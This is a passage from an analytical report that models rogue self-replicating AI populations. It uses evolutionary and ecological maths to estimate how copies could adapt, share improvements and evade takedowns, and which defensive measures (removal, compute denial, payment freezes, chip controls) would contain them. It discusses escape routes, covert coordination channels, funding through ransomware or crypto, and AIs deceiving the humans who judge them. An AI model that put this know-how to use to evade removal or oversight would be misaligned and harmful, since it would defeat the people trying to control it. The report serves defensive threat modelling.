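A value of 0.01 for U is therefore plausible for this kind of search. The estimate is crude, because not every step that led to the best agent was an improvement. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, two of the best agent's ancestors scored worse than their parents.

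### Searching without a score

All of these systems used a score to check fairly quickly whether a change had worked. Novikov and colleagues say that AlphaEvolve cannot take on tasks that require manual experiments. A good score also takes a lot of work to build. According to *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), experts spent many months working out the constraints and scores that steered AlphaEvolve towards valid answers.

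Scores can also be misleading. Pelleriti and colleagues ran the best programs from the contest problems on hidden tests that the search had not used. Two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30 per cent of the problems, meaning that they had improved on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve gained on the visible tests but lost 1,610 rating points on the hidden ones.

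A rogue agent could measure some traits well. It could time how long a new copy takes to set up, check whether the copy answers requests, and add up the server costs. It would get almost no feedback on how well it avoids takedowns. If a change makes a copy easier to find, the defenders remove that copy, and the agent gets no error message explaining why. The other copies might notice that it had stopped answering, but a failed payment or a wiped machine would look the same. If a change works, the copy keeps running, and the agent might have to wait weeks to be sure that the change helped.

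A small population would make it much harder for agents to learn which of their tricks against takedowns worked, because each test would take longer. Suppose that defenders remove 10 per cent of copies each week, and that one change halves the rate to 5 per cent. The agents give the change to half the population and compare losses. By the usual statistical standard, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real effect and a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, they would need about 435 copies in each half for a one-week test. A population of 100 would need about nine weeks, assuming that it replaced the copies it lost. If the change only cut removals from 10 to 9 per cent, 100 copies would need more than five years, and 10,000 copies would need about three weeks.

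Agents could build a substitute score, for example by testing themselves against any detection software they could obtain. They would then adapt to that software, and might do no better against defenders who used something else.

Variants that last longer could still spread without a score. Variants that help copies avoid removal would probably still be fairly rare, and unless copies shared them, most would vanish by chance and the rest would spread slowly. U would be higher than for random changes, because an agent should guess better than chance at what gives it away, but it would be lower than in systems like AlphaEvolve.

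### Improvements that every copy adopts

If copies can reach one another, an agent that finds an improvement could send it to all of them, and they could install it within hours. The improvement then doesn't have to survive a period when only one or two copies carry it, so the chance of establishing, 2s, drops out of the formula and the wait falls from 1/(2NUs) to 1/(NU). In a population of 100 with U = 0.00001, the wait for an improvement with a 10 per cent advantage falls from 5,000 generations to 1,000. Sharing helps more with smaller improvements, making the wait fifty times shorter for a 1 per cent advantage, compared with five times shorter for a 10 per cent advantage. If copies shared only a tenth of their improvements, the wait for a 10 per cent advantage would be about 3,600 generations.

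Sharing also removes the wait for an improvement to sweep through the population, which matters most when there are many copies. A population of 100,000 would gain an improvement every generation instead of every 46, because competition between lineages would no longer eliminate most of the improvements they find. The speed of adaptation would then be NUs, proportional to the number of copies at every population size. Defenders would face faster adaptation, but removing copies would slow it more. Reducing 10 million copies to 100,000 would make adaptation a hundred times slower with sharing, but only about a third slower without it.

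That calculation assumes that every copy finds something different. Pelleriti and colleagues tested this indirectly. They took 36 moments when a search had reached a new best score and, for each one, gave a model the same prompt ten more times. The model almost never wrote the same program again, but the new programs typically recovered 76 per cent of the original score. Copies of one model working from the same notes would probably keep arriving at similar ideas. Many discoveries in a large population would then be duplicates, so extra copies would add less than the formula implies, and losing them would slow improvement less.

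The agents in the Hugging Face incident pooled what they learned, but they did so inside one company's test. To do the same, copies scattered across hacked machines would have to find one another and keep a communication channel open. Defenders who found the channel could read the messages or use it to locate copies.

Sharing everything also has drawbacks for the population itself. Lange and colleagues divided ShinkaEvolve's programs into separate groups and let programs move between them only occasionally. They kept each group's best program in its own group so that the groups would not all settle too early on the same approach. A rogue population that adopted every improvement at once would lose this variety. Every copy would also install any change that looked good on a misleading score, and a single error could expose them all.

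### Improvements from outside

Companies and researchers will keep improving AI, and rogue copies could use what they publish. This source of improvements does not depend on N. If outside improvements arrive at a rate E per generation and every copy adopts them, the wait for the next improvement of either kind is 1/(NU + E).

Suppose that a generation lasts two days and that a better open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, comes out every three months, or about every 45 generations. If each member has a 0.00001 chance per generation of finding an improvement (U = 0.00001), a population of 100 that shared all its finds would wait 1,000 generations on average for an improvement of its own. In that time it would receive about 22 better models from outside, and so would a population of 10.

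The Darwin Gödel Machine offers some evidence on how well agents can switch models. Its agents improved while running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Zhang and colleagues then replaced with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The starting agent solved 19 per cent of the SWE-bench tasks, no better than before, while the best evolved agent went from 50 per cent to 59.5 per cent. On a third model, o3-mini, the starting agent solved 23 per cent and the evolved agent 33 per cent. The code that the agents had written for one model was still useful on others. A rogue lineage could likewise keep its notes and tools when it changed models.

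Published research can help in the same way. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) describes a system that looks up relevant research before proposing each change. The system produced better algorithms than evolutionary search alone.

Taking in outside models has limits. A larger model needs more powerful machines, which compute denial makes harder to get. A new model might also refuse to take part, as GPT-5.4 often did in Palisade's tests, and a lineage that switched to such a model could stop copying itself.

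### Learning within one copy's life

The formulas treat each new copy as one trial and ignore any changes to a copy after it starts. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng et al., 2025) defines a self-evolving agent as one that changes its own weights, memory, tools or structure in response to experience, with lasting effects on its behavior. It may do this during a task or between tasks. The survey describes self-evolution without any human help as an aspiration so far.

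An agent like this tries many changes in one working life. If it tries k changes and each has a chance u of helping, the chance that it has at least one improvement to pass on is U = 1 − (1 − u)^k. With 50 attempts and a one in 1,000 chance of success for each, U is about 0.05. The agent also needs to recognise the change that worked, which again favours traits it can measure.

Denying rogue AIs computing power does less to slow their adaptation if copies can learn while they run. A shortage of computing power means that fewer new copies start, but the running copies would keep improving. Their improvement depends on the total running time of all copies, not on how often new ones start, and even a single copy could adapt.

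Takedowns also do more damage to such a population because removing a copy destroys whatever it had learned and not yet saved elsewhere or sent to others. Killing a bacterium removes one set of genes that its relatives probably share, whereas removing an agent that has worked for a month without saving its notes destroys a month of experience.

### A model of AIs that design their successors

In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) replaces random mutation with design. In the standard biological model, types mutate back and forth among a finite set, and the population eventually settles into a stable mixture of them. Harris instead models AI programs as an endlessly branching tree. Each program has some probability of designing each of its possible successors, and a lineage never returns to an earlier design. Humans decide how much computing power each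 program's descendants receive, and this allocation is the program's fitness.

A program may design a successor slightly worse than itself, which then designs a worse one again, and nothing in the basic model prevents fitness from falling to zero. Whether a lineage lasts depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the long-run average growth rate of all its descendants together. A very successful program's lineage can therefore die out if the program designs poor successors.

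Fitness does rise reliably under a further condition, which Harris calls η-locking. Every program must have at least some fixed chance, η, of producing a locked copy of itself that makes only exact copies. Locked copies preserve a lineage's gains in fitness while its other copies vary. If fitness also has an upper limit, the population's average fitness approaches the highest value any program on the tree can reach.

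AI agents could easily preserve earlier versions of themselves, because a computer can copy weights and code exactly. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues kept an archive of earlier agents and let the search return to any of them. When they kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later improvements harder to reach, and the agents improved less. A rogue agent that rewrote itself freely would run the same risk unless it left unchanged copies running or stored old versions. Takedowns that happened to remove the unchanged copies would weaken that protection.

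Harris also considers AIs that gain computing power partly by deceiving the people who judge them. If real ability and deception each add to fitness and evolve independently, selection under η-locking pushes both to their maximum. He tentatively suggests that humans allocate computing power by objective tests rather than their own judgement. Rogue agents would obtain their own computing power, so they would not depend on human judges for it. Takedowns would still select for agents that avoid notice.

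Harris describes the model as extremely simplified. Its AIs design their successors deliberately, but they do not communicate or form coalitions. They also cannot change their design approach in response to other AIs or to human actions such as takedowns. Lineages cannot merge their code or reuse parts of earlier systems.

The larger gap for a strategy of keeping numbers small is that the model tracks each design's share of the population and leaves out chance. It treats a design with a share of one in 1,000 the same way whether the population has a million copies or 100, although a population of 100 would probably contain no copy of that design. The model can show that designing successors does not guarantee progress, but it cannot show how much a smaller population would slow progress. Estimating that would require a version that tracks a limited number of individual copies, any of which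 could be lost by chance.

### Fewer copies, fewer trials

Directed variation still requires a model to write each proposed change and a machine to test it, so a population with few copies and little computing power can write and test fewer changes. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that AlphaEvolve gives each test a fixed time limit, so the processor time used for tests grows in proportion to the number of requests to the model. AlphaEvolve can use about 100 hours of computing to test one candidate. A rogue population with 100 machines would need all of them for an hour to run one such test.

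Compute denial would also lower U. AlphaEvolve's results improved with the strength of its models, and copies on weak hardware would have to run smaller models, which would presumably propose worse changes. Redesigning the model would be even harder. Zhang and colleagues left training new models out of the Darwin Gödel Machine because it would have taken too much computing, and one run took about two weeks even without that training. A rogue population short of computing power would mostly be limited to changing its notes, prompts, tools and code.

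The limit is severe on very poor hardware. AgenticEvolve and the two methods closest to it in cost each generated between 7 million and 13 million tokens to work on their twelve equations. Anthropic's linked TV boxes ran at 0.39 tokens per second, so generating that many would take them between seven and thirteen months, and they would be running a weaker model.

The same search is cheap with ordinary access to a commercial model. AgenticEvolve's twelve equations cost 6.50 dollars in total. LLM-SR, which scored every sample, used 185 million tokens, and these made up most of a 111-dollar total. A rogue agent with a working payment card could afford a lot of searching, so defenders would have to cut off its money and accounts as well as its processors.

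How much a lineage gains from large numbers also depends on how it searches for improvements. *The Little Scientist* (2026) compares evolutionary search, which many machines can easily share, with an approach in which an agent predicts why a change should help, tests it and studies detailed feedback before the next attempt. Because the second approach is sequential, extra copies would speed it up much less, and removing copies would slow the adaptation of a population that relied on it less. But the approach depends on detailed feedback about each failure, which a takedown does not provide.

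The table gives the average wait, in generations, for the next useful change that establishes or that every copy adopts. It assumes a 10 per cent advantage and that each new copy's chance of success stays the same as the population shrinks.

| Copies running | U = 0.00001, not shared | U = 0.00001, shared | U = 0.01, not shared | U = 0.01, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
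| 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5 | 1 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 10,000 | 50 | 10 |

In every column, a tenfold cut in copies makes the wait ten times longer, so the number of useful changes still depends on the number of copies. But the waits may not be long. If a generation lasts two days, a population of 100 waits 27 years in the first column and two days in the last. With U = 0.01 and no sharing, the larger populations would also lose many of their improvements to competition, so cutting them from 1,000 copies to 100 would slow adaptation less than tenfold.

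The right-hand columns probably describe traits that agents can measure for themselves, such as how fast and cheaply they copy. Traits that help them avoid takedowns probably belong further to the left, because agents would struggle to tell which changes had worked, and a small population would make that harder. Sharing is easier to achieve than a high U because it requires only a working channel between copies. Defenders should therefore not count on chance to remove useful variants while they are rare. The table omits improvements from outside because they would arrive just as often in a population of 10 as in one of 1,000.

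## Removing copies and denying computing power

Either taking down copies or denying computing power could hold a rogue AI population at 1,000 copies. But a population held down by takedowns can rebound after a small improvement in how it copies itself, and to stay the same size it has to start many more new copies than one limited by computing power.

### Growth, removal and carrying capacity

Ecologists usually describe a population with limited resources by the logistic equation. With removal included, it is

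dN/dt = rN(1 − N/K) − cN

N is the number of running copies, and dN/dt is the change in that number per day. The growth rate, r, is the fraction by which the population would grow each day with unlimited computing power and no removals, so r = 0.10 means about 10 per cent a day. K is the carrying capacity, set by the available computing power. As N approaches K, the term in brackets falls to zero and growth stops. The removal rate, c, is the fraction of running copies that defenders take down each day.

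The population stops changing when growth balances removal, which happens at

N = K(1 − c/r)

If c is as large as r or larger, the population dies out.

Suppose that r = 0.10 a day, K = 100,000 and c = 0.099, so the population settles at 1,000. If the copies then become 10 per cent better at copying themselves, raising r to 0.11, the population settles at 10,000, which is ten times larger. If defenders had instead cut K to 1,000 and removed no copies, the population would settle at 1,000 whether r was 0.10 or 0.11.

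Removal alone is this sensitive because holding a population at 1 per cent of its capacity means removing copies almost as fast as an unhindered population would grow. If an unhindered population doubles in D days and defenders take T days to remove half of any group of copies, the formula becomes N = K(1 − D/T). In the example, D is 6.9 and T is 7.0. Cutting T by two hours would wipe the population out, and adding half a day would leave about 7,600 copies, so defenders could not control removal precisely enough to hold the population at 1,000.

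Combining the two methods makes the result much steadier. Each row of the table holds the population at 1,000 copies when r is 0.10.

| Carrying capacity (K) | Removal rate per day (c) | Copies if r rises to 0.11 | Copies removed per day at r = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.099 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.09 | 1,818 | 90 |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 1,091 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

In the first row, the population would rebound by about 1 per cent a day at first and take about 200 days to reach 5,000, so defenders who counted accurately could raise c to 0.109 and bring it back down. But removal is also slow to shrink a population that has already filled its capacity. With a removal rate of 0.099, a population of 100,000 copies would take three months to fall to 10,000 and nearly two years to fall to 2,000.

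The last column matters for adaptation. A population that loses 99 copies a day has to start 99 more to stay the same size, besides replacing those that stop by themselves. Suppose copies run for 100 days on average if nobody removes them. The population under removal then starts about 109 new copies a day, and the population short of computing power starts ten. If one new copy in 100,000 is an improvement, the first population produces an improvement every two and a half years and the second every 27 years. If one in 100 is an improvement, the first produces about one a day and the second one every ten days. The gap would be narrower for agents that learn while they run, because their learning depends on total running time, which is the same in both populations.

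The population also grows through different improvements under each method. Under removal, once a variant that copies itself 10 per cent faster has spread, the population is ten times as large and produces improvements ten times as often. Under compute denial, faster copying does not raise the final population. A variant that needs less computing power raises K, but only in proportion, so halving the computing power each copy needs would double the population.

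All of this assumes that each copy's daily risk of removal doesn't depend on the size of the population. A team with limited staff might instead remove a fixed number of copies. At 99 removals a day, a population of 900 would die out, but one of 1,100 would grow faster than the team could remove copies and reach about 99,000. The risk could also rise with numbers, because a large population is easier to notice. If c were N divided by 10,000, the population would settle at about 990, and raising r to 0.11 would increase it only to about 1,090. This would be the most favorable case for keeping numbers small, but the last few copies would be very hard to remove.

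### Copies that work together

The logistic equation also treats r as the same in small and large populations, but r might be lower in small ones if copies need each other's help to break into new machines. *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) models this case. In each period, the copies make one joint attempt to access more machines, which succeeds with probability p. Success adds κ new copies for every existing one, while a fraction μ of the existing copies is lost. The population therefore grows only if p exceeds μ/κ.

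If copies work alone, their chance of success does not depend on how many there are, and a population that can grow at all can grow from any size. Crawley and Tanaka assume that if copies pool their work, each doubling of the population cuts the chance of failure by a fixed percentage. The population then shrinks below a critical size and grows above it, which ecologists call a strong Allee effect. In their example, 16 copies succeed 10 per cent of the time, the population needs a 20 per cent success rate to avoid shrinking, and each doubling cuts the chance of failure by about 2.4 per cent, so the critical size is 463 copies.

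If defenders got a population below its critical size, it would shrink by itself, so they would not have to find every copy. Removing copies faster would also raise the critical size. By the researchers' formula, increasing losses by a quarter would raise it from 463 to about 2,900. Cutting the copies' communication channels would help for the same reason.

However, nobody has measured these numbers for a rogue population, and the critical size is very sensitive to them. If cooperation helped twice as much, the critical size would fall from 463 copies to 86. Crawley and Tanaka call the model a toy theory and offer it as a common framework for discussing the safety of AI populations. One recommendation they draw from it is that AI companies should gradually increase the number of agents they run together. They note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem but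 has published results on hacking tasks only for groups of up to 16. Defenders could not rely on a threshold without knowing where it was, but the model gives some reason to expect that the last stages of removal might be easier than the logistic equation implies.

### What defenders can act on

Six kinds of measure would change r, K or c. They differ in who can use them.

| Measure | Who can use it | Main effect |
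|---|---|---|
| Removing running copies | Hosts, cloud companies, police | Raises c |
| Cancelling accounts and payments | AI developers, cloud companies, banks | Raises c and lowers K |
| Checking customers who rent processors | Cloud and data centre companies | Lowers K |
| Tracking advanced chips | Governments, chip makers, exporters | Lowers K |
| Protecting model weights | AI developers | Lowers r |
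| Patching vulnerable machines | Owners, software makers | Lowers r and K |

A cloud company can normally shut down a copy on its own servers under its terms of service, but it cannot do so on somebody else's machines. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation and has no exemption for private defenders, and police generally need a warrant. Removing a population spread across several countries would require several authorities to act. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that no party could enforce a shutdown of the whole population once it was loose.

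Governments might also hesitate. RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that working out who was behind the attack was a key need in shaping the international response. Developers could move faster against copies in their own systems, and RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025) recommends that they prepare rapid and flexible ways to contain them, though this advice has no legal force.

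**Accounts and payments.** The effect of cancelling an account depends on whether the model is open-weight or closed. In the experiments in *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), agents built on open-weight models had to copy the full weights to each new location, while agents built on closed models copied only their software and settings and kept using the developer's servers. Closed-model copies can multiply quickly, so their growth rate r is high, but the developer can cut off many of them at once. This would take longer if the copies used stolen accounts, because the developer would first have to distinguish them from the real customers.

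Copies that rent their own processors need a steady income. Air and colleagues put the cost of the hardware at 1 to 2 dollars an hour for Qwen3.6-27B and 5 to 8 dollars for Qwen3.5-122B. A thousand copies of the smaller model would cost 24,000 to 48,000 dollars a day. For a population that supports itself, K is its income divided by the cost of a copy. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, thought that agents could probably earn enough from ordinary online work to keep running, though not to train new models. He also noted that the average ransomware payment in 2024 was about 5 million dollars, which would support the thousand copies for between three and seven months. Rohlf expected agents to turn to cryptocurrency and other online financial services, because banks generally have to identify their customers. Freezing money would work best when it passes through a company that is legally required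 to check its customers.

The strongest new legal measure is an American export rule, though its purpose is to limit China's access to chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued an interim final rule on remote access to advanced chips. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop buyers from getting around export restrictions by using data centres in third countries. The rule took effect on 19 November, but the public can comment until 19 January 2027, so the details could still change.

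The main provision requires a supplier to get a licence to send chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to certain companies. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says that these are companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a group of countries that includes China. The limit is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 processors, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Suppliers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are in this group, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) says that a refusal to answer counts as a warning sign. The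 rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes this requirement to the risk that buyers there would pass the chips on.

This would do little to reduce K for a rogue population. The checks are about who owns a customer, so they would not detect an agent renting through an apparently ordinary business in another country. The limit is also far too high. At two H100s per copy, 750 processors would run 375 copies of Qwen3.5-122B, and a population scattered over many data centres would use only a few processors in each. The records might still help investigators after the event. A Malaysian plan to make data centres disclose their processor imports and power use, also reported by The Vanguard USA, might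 help too, since it could expose an undeclared cluster.

**Model weights.** Better security at AI companies would keep the strongest models out of rogue hands, so copies would have to use weaker ones and would presumably break into machines less often. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, created an export control on the weights of some advanced models. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that the November rule removed this control. The government had never enforced it, so its removal changes little in practice. Weight security does not help with models whose weights are already public. All the models that copied themselves in Palisade's tests were of this kind, and in some runs the agent chose to download the weights from Hugging Face instead of copying them from the first machine.

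**Patching.** Fixing vulnerable machines lowers r, because copies have to search longer for a way in, and K, because fewer machines are open to them. It doesn't affect copies that pay for their computing power. The machine's owner usually decides whether to patch it, and Gulf News (2026) reports that schools, hospitals and water companies can take years to update their software and build defences. AI might speed this up. Rohlf expects AI's ability to find flaws to help defenders more than attackers, because defenders can use it to fix their systems first.

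No single measure lowers K by much while other sources of computing power stay open. Suppose that hacked machines could support 60,000 copies and rented ones 40,000. If defenders ended every illicit rental but removed no copies, the population in the logistic model would level off at a K of 60,000 instead of 100,000. A cut of that size has little effect on how fast a population adapts when its lineages compete.

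### Whether defenders could find the copies

Removing copies depends on finding them, and there are two opposed views of how hard that would be. In the pessimistic view, presented in METR's 2024 rogue replication threat model, rogue agents might spread themselves over many hidden clusters of processors, and authorities might find it impractical to locate enough of these clusters.

Air and colleagues list signs that would reveal a copy, including very large file transfers, unusual processor use and scanning of other machines. They say defenders might miss these signs because companies that work with AI move large models around every day, and because the copies in the tests did not all set themselves up in the same way. Defenders might also be too slow. Making a copy took 30 to 60 minutes, while the paper cites a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant that puts the median time for a company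 to detect an intrusion at ten days.

Suppose a population doubles every two days, roughly the speed Anthropic expects on household devices, and defenders need ten days to remove half of any group of copies. By the formula N = K(1 − D/T), the population would settle at 80 per cent of K, so removal would achieve little. To eradicate it, defenders would have to remove half of any group within two days. At the doubling time of 53 minutes implied by Palisade's simulator, they would have less than an hour. Mandiant's figure covers intrusions in general and counts only the time to detection, so it is a rough guide to T. A copy that keeps expensive processors busy might be easier to notice than an intruder quietly stealing data, though its host would still have to investigate.

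Rohlf was optimistic, calling the likelihood of autonomous replication "extremely low in the short to medium term". He argued that an agent needs particular processors and either the money to rent them or a reliable way to break into them. He compared rogue agents with internet worms, programs that spread by themselves between machines. Early worms could reach more than a tenth of all internet hosts within hours. They became rarer because software grew harder to exploit, owners patched it sooner, defenders organised to shut worms down, and the internet became less uniform. Criminals and spies also found that a good vulnerability was worth more if they used it quietly. He thought an AI agent would face the same obstacles and could not examine a distant system closely enough to find reliable ways in.

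Part of this argument is out of date. Rohlf wrote in October 2024 that no existing model had the hacking ability needed to replicate. Since then, Claude Opus 4.6 has hacked a server and set up a working model in most of Palisade's test runs, and OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face's real systems. The economic part has held up better, since Air and colleagues also think a rogue agent's main difficulty would probably be finding suitable machines.

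METR and Rohlf disagree about the danger, but much of what they say is compatible. METR argues that hidden copies are hard to remove, which concerns c, while Rohlf argues that copies have trouble spreading and paying for themselves, which concerns r and K. If both are right, a rogue population would be small because computing power was scarce, and would persist because nobody could find every copy. Defenders would then gain more from making computing power even scarcer than from chasing each copy.

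The researchers Gulf News interviewed in September 2026 had the same disagreement. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described an agent that pays for its own computing power, or runs on the account of somebody who hasn't noticed, so that nobody can turn it off. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, thought this unrealistic because the best current models need massive data centres and very few places in the world could host them. He also said the fears would seem more realistic if there were evidence that a model could replicate itself on other systems. Palisade had published such evidence in May, although for much smaller models than those he had in mind.

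### Measures of last resort

In the RAND study *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considered three options the United States could use alone and at short notice if a rogue AI had spread around the world and threatened a catastrophe. He found none of them reliable.

The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, where the electromagnetic pulse would cut K by destroying electronics on the ground. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take around 150. Ordinary building materials would shield many of the computers inside. The pulses might do more damage to the power grids that people need than to the computers, and other nuclear states could mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

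The second is to shut down the internet, which would lower r by making it hard for copies to reach new machines or coordinate. The United States would have to control most of the large networks that carry the world's traffic, many of which are foreign. Disabling the system that translates website names into numerical addresses looks more feasible, since nine of the 12 organisations that run its central servers are American. But many networks keep their own records of these addresses, and an AI could use the numbers directly. Physically disconnecting the internet would involve more than 1,000 exchange points and about 600 undersea cables. With any of these methods, existing copies would keep running, and defenders would have to remove them without the internet.

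The third option is to use other AI systems against the rogue one. Some would copy themselves onto machines and use up the computing power, which lowers K. Others would hunt copies and delete them, which raises c. Vermeer thinks this is more likely to work than the other two options, partly because the hunters could use whole data centres while the rogue AI had to scavenge for computing power. But he calls it highly speculative. Tightly controlled hunters might lose to a rogue AI without such limits, and loosening their limits might let them escape control too. The systems that copy themselves would also form a new self-replicating population that could modify itself.

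Vermeer left out local measures, such as isolating part of a network or cutting power to a data centre, because they could not work worldwide. He notes that these measures would probably be better wherever defenders could identify specific targets. His pessimism therefore applies to a population that has already grown very large. Defenders facing a few hundred copies in known places would do better to use the local measures, which are cheaper and can be repeated.

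### The smallest population that can run

Each copy needs a minimum amount of computing power to run. In Palisade's tests, Qwen3.5-122B needed two H100 processors and about 119 gigabytes of storage for its weights, while Qwen3.6-27B needed a single A100, an older processor with the same 80 gigabytes of memory as the H100. If defenders left a rogue lineage only separate machines with one such processor each, K for the larger model on that set-up would be zero, however many machines there were, but the smaller model could still run on all of them.

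K therefore depends on which model the copies use. A hundred H100s could run about 50 copies of the larger model or 100 of the smaller one. A lineage short of hardware could keep its numbers up by switching to a smaller model, but it would probably become worse at hacking and improving itself. A newer small model can still beat an older large one, as Qwen3.6-27B beat Qwen3.5-122B in Palisade's tests. Several agents can also share one running model, as agents in a company's system often do. Defenders who counted machines would then underestimate the number of agents, though shutting down one machine would stop every agent that relied on it. Crawley and Tanaka count a controlling agent and the helpers it directs as one member of a population, which avoids inflating N with helpers that cannot spread on their own.

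A copy of the smaller model that rents its processor must also earn at least 24 to 48 dollars a day. If the average copy cannot do that, adding more copies working separately will not help, and the population will shrink until it finds computing power it does not have to pay for.

For the strongest models, the hardware minimum could be a barrier, as Thickstun objects. A lineage that needed a large part of a data centre for each copy would have a very low K and would be easy to notice. But the minimum for a model good enough to copy itself is falling. Air and colleagues say that both of the smaller models that replicated can run on high-end consumer graphics cards. Controls on data centre chips would not cover those cards, and Anthropic's experiments with TV boxes, though slow, used even cheaper devices. If defenders relied only on restricting advanced processors to keep a population small,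 K would rise as small models improved, even with the restrictions still in place.

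## What repeated cuts do to rare variants

The waiting times so far assume that a population stays the same size. A rogue AI population under attack would more likely shrink in each takedown and grow back before the next one. Biologists call a sharp, temporary cut in numbers a bottleneck. The simplest bottleneck removes copies at random, as might happen if hosts wiped machines without knowing which variants ran on them. A real takedown would remove some variants more often than others, but the random case shows the effect of chance alone.

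If a population of 1,000 copies doubles every generation until defenders cut it from 64,000 back to 1,000, its mean size over the seven generations from 1,000 to 64,000 is about 18,000. Its effective population size, which reflects the influence of chance, is only about 3,500.

The figures differ because luck matters most when few copies are running. In a population of N copies, one generation of random successes and failures shifts a variant's frequency by an amount whose variance is proportional to 1/N. These variances add up over the generations, so the right thing to average is 1/N. Averaging 1/N and then converting the result back into a number of copies gives the harmonic mean:

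7 ÷ (1/1,000 + 1/2,000 + 1/4,000 + … + 1/64,000) ≈ 3,500

The generation at 1,000 copies accounts for half of the sum in brackets, and the generation at 64,000 accounts for less than 1 per cent. If defenders waited one more generation and cut the population at 128,000, its mean size would rise to about 32,000, but its effective size would rise only to about 4,000.

In the running example, where U = 0.00001 and s = 0.1, the next improvement that establishes takes about 140 generations to appear in a population with an effective size of 3,500. Using the mean size instead would give 28 generations. In a population held steadily at 1,000, it would take 500 generations, so letting the population regrow between cuts removes more than two-thirds of that delay.

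Strictly, the harmonic mean describes variants that neither help nor harm, so it gives only a rough estimate of the wait for beneficial ones. Campos and Wahl (2009), in *The Effects of Population Bottlenecks on Clonal Interference*, defined a separate effective size for adaptation. This size predicts the speed of adaptation well when beneficial variants are rare and when a few compete, but it fails when the product of population size and mutation rate is extremely large.

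### Early and late variants

A neutral variant, one that doesn't affect growth, is much more likely to survive a cut if it appeared soon after the previous cut.

| Population size when the variant appears | Copies carrying it at the cut | Chance that at least one survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 64 | 63% |
| 2,000 | 32 | 40% |
| 8,000 | 8 | 12% |
| 32,000 | 2 | 3% |
| 64,000 | 1 | 1.6% |

Each copy has a one in 64 chance of surviving a cut. A variant that appears in one copy just after a cut has 64 copies by the next cut, and the chance that all of them are lost is (63/64)^64, or about 37 per cent. A variant that appears in the last generation before a cut has only one copy, so its chance of being lost is 63/64, or about 98 per cent.

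But late variants are much more numerous, which roughly makes up for their poor odds. The first doubling adds 1,000 copies, about 400 of which have descendants after the cut. The last doubling adds 32,000, about 500 of which survive. In *Evaluating the impact of population bottlenecks in experimental evolution*, Wahl, Gerrish and Saika-Voivod (2002) found more generally that surviving mutations are equally likely to have arisen at any time during growth.

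A 10 per cent growth advantage raises the earliest variants' chance of surviving the next cut from 63 to 83 per cent, because they have six doublings in which to outgrow the rest. It does not help a variant that appears in the last generation before the cut.

These odds assume that removing a copy destroys its variant, which would often be untrue if the agent had already saved or shared its notes.

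### Which cuts speed adaptation most

A deeper cut destroys more new variants, but it also gives the surviving ones longer to grow before the next cut. Wahl and colleagues worked out which depth lets the most beneficial mutations through. Suppose that the population always regrows to the same peak and that each cut divides it by D, so that D = 8 leaves one copy in eight. The number of improvements that arise in one cycle and go on to establish is then proportional to

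(ln D)² / D

The division by D reflects the number of copies left to start the next cycle. One factor of ln D comes from the length of the growth period, during which new variants arise. The other comes from each variant's advantage, which compounds over that period. The expression is largest when ln D = 2, or D is about 7.4, so a cut that leaves 13.5 per cent of the population helps adaptation most. A 100-fold cut lets through 39 per cent as many improvements per cycle as that cut does, and a 1,000-fold cut lets through 9 per cent as many.

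A defender who removes seven copies in eight and then lets the population recover would therefore be close to the worst case. Wahl writes in *Three surprising predictions from modeling evolution experiments* that cuts lower every beneficial mutation's chance of taking over but can still speed up adaptation if they are neither too severe nor too frequent. In the usual model of a constant population, half of all offspring die in every generation, whereas nearly all offspring live between cuts, so a new variant can multiply with little risk.

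The figure of 7.4 depends on counting improvements per cycle and assuming the same time between cuts, however deep they are. In *Frequent, infinitesimal bottlenecks maximize the rate of microbial adaptation*, Delaney, Letten and Engelstädter (2023) varied both the timing and depth of cuts, and concluded that adaptation is fastest when cuts are very small and very frequent. Both analyses imply that rare, deep cuts slow adaptation more than shallow ones.

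A new variant's chance of taking over also depends on which trait improves. Wahl modelled viruses that burst out of infected cells and then either infect another cell or get cleared. Among mutations with the same overall fitness, those that reduced clearance always had the best chance of taking over, and those that increased the number of viruses per burst had the worst. If rogue agents behaved similarly, a new variant that was harder to remove would be less likely to vanish while rare than an equally fit variant that started more copies.

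### A test with bacteria

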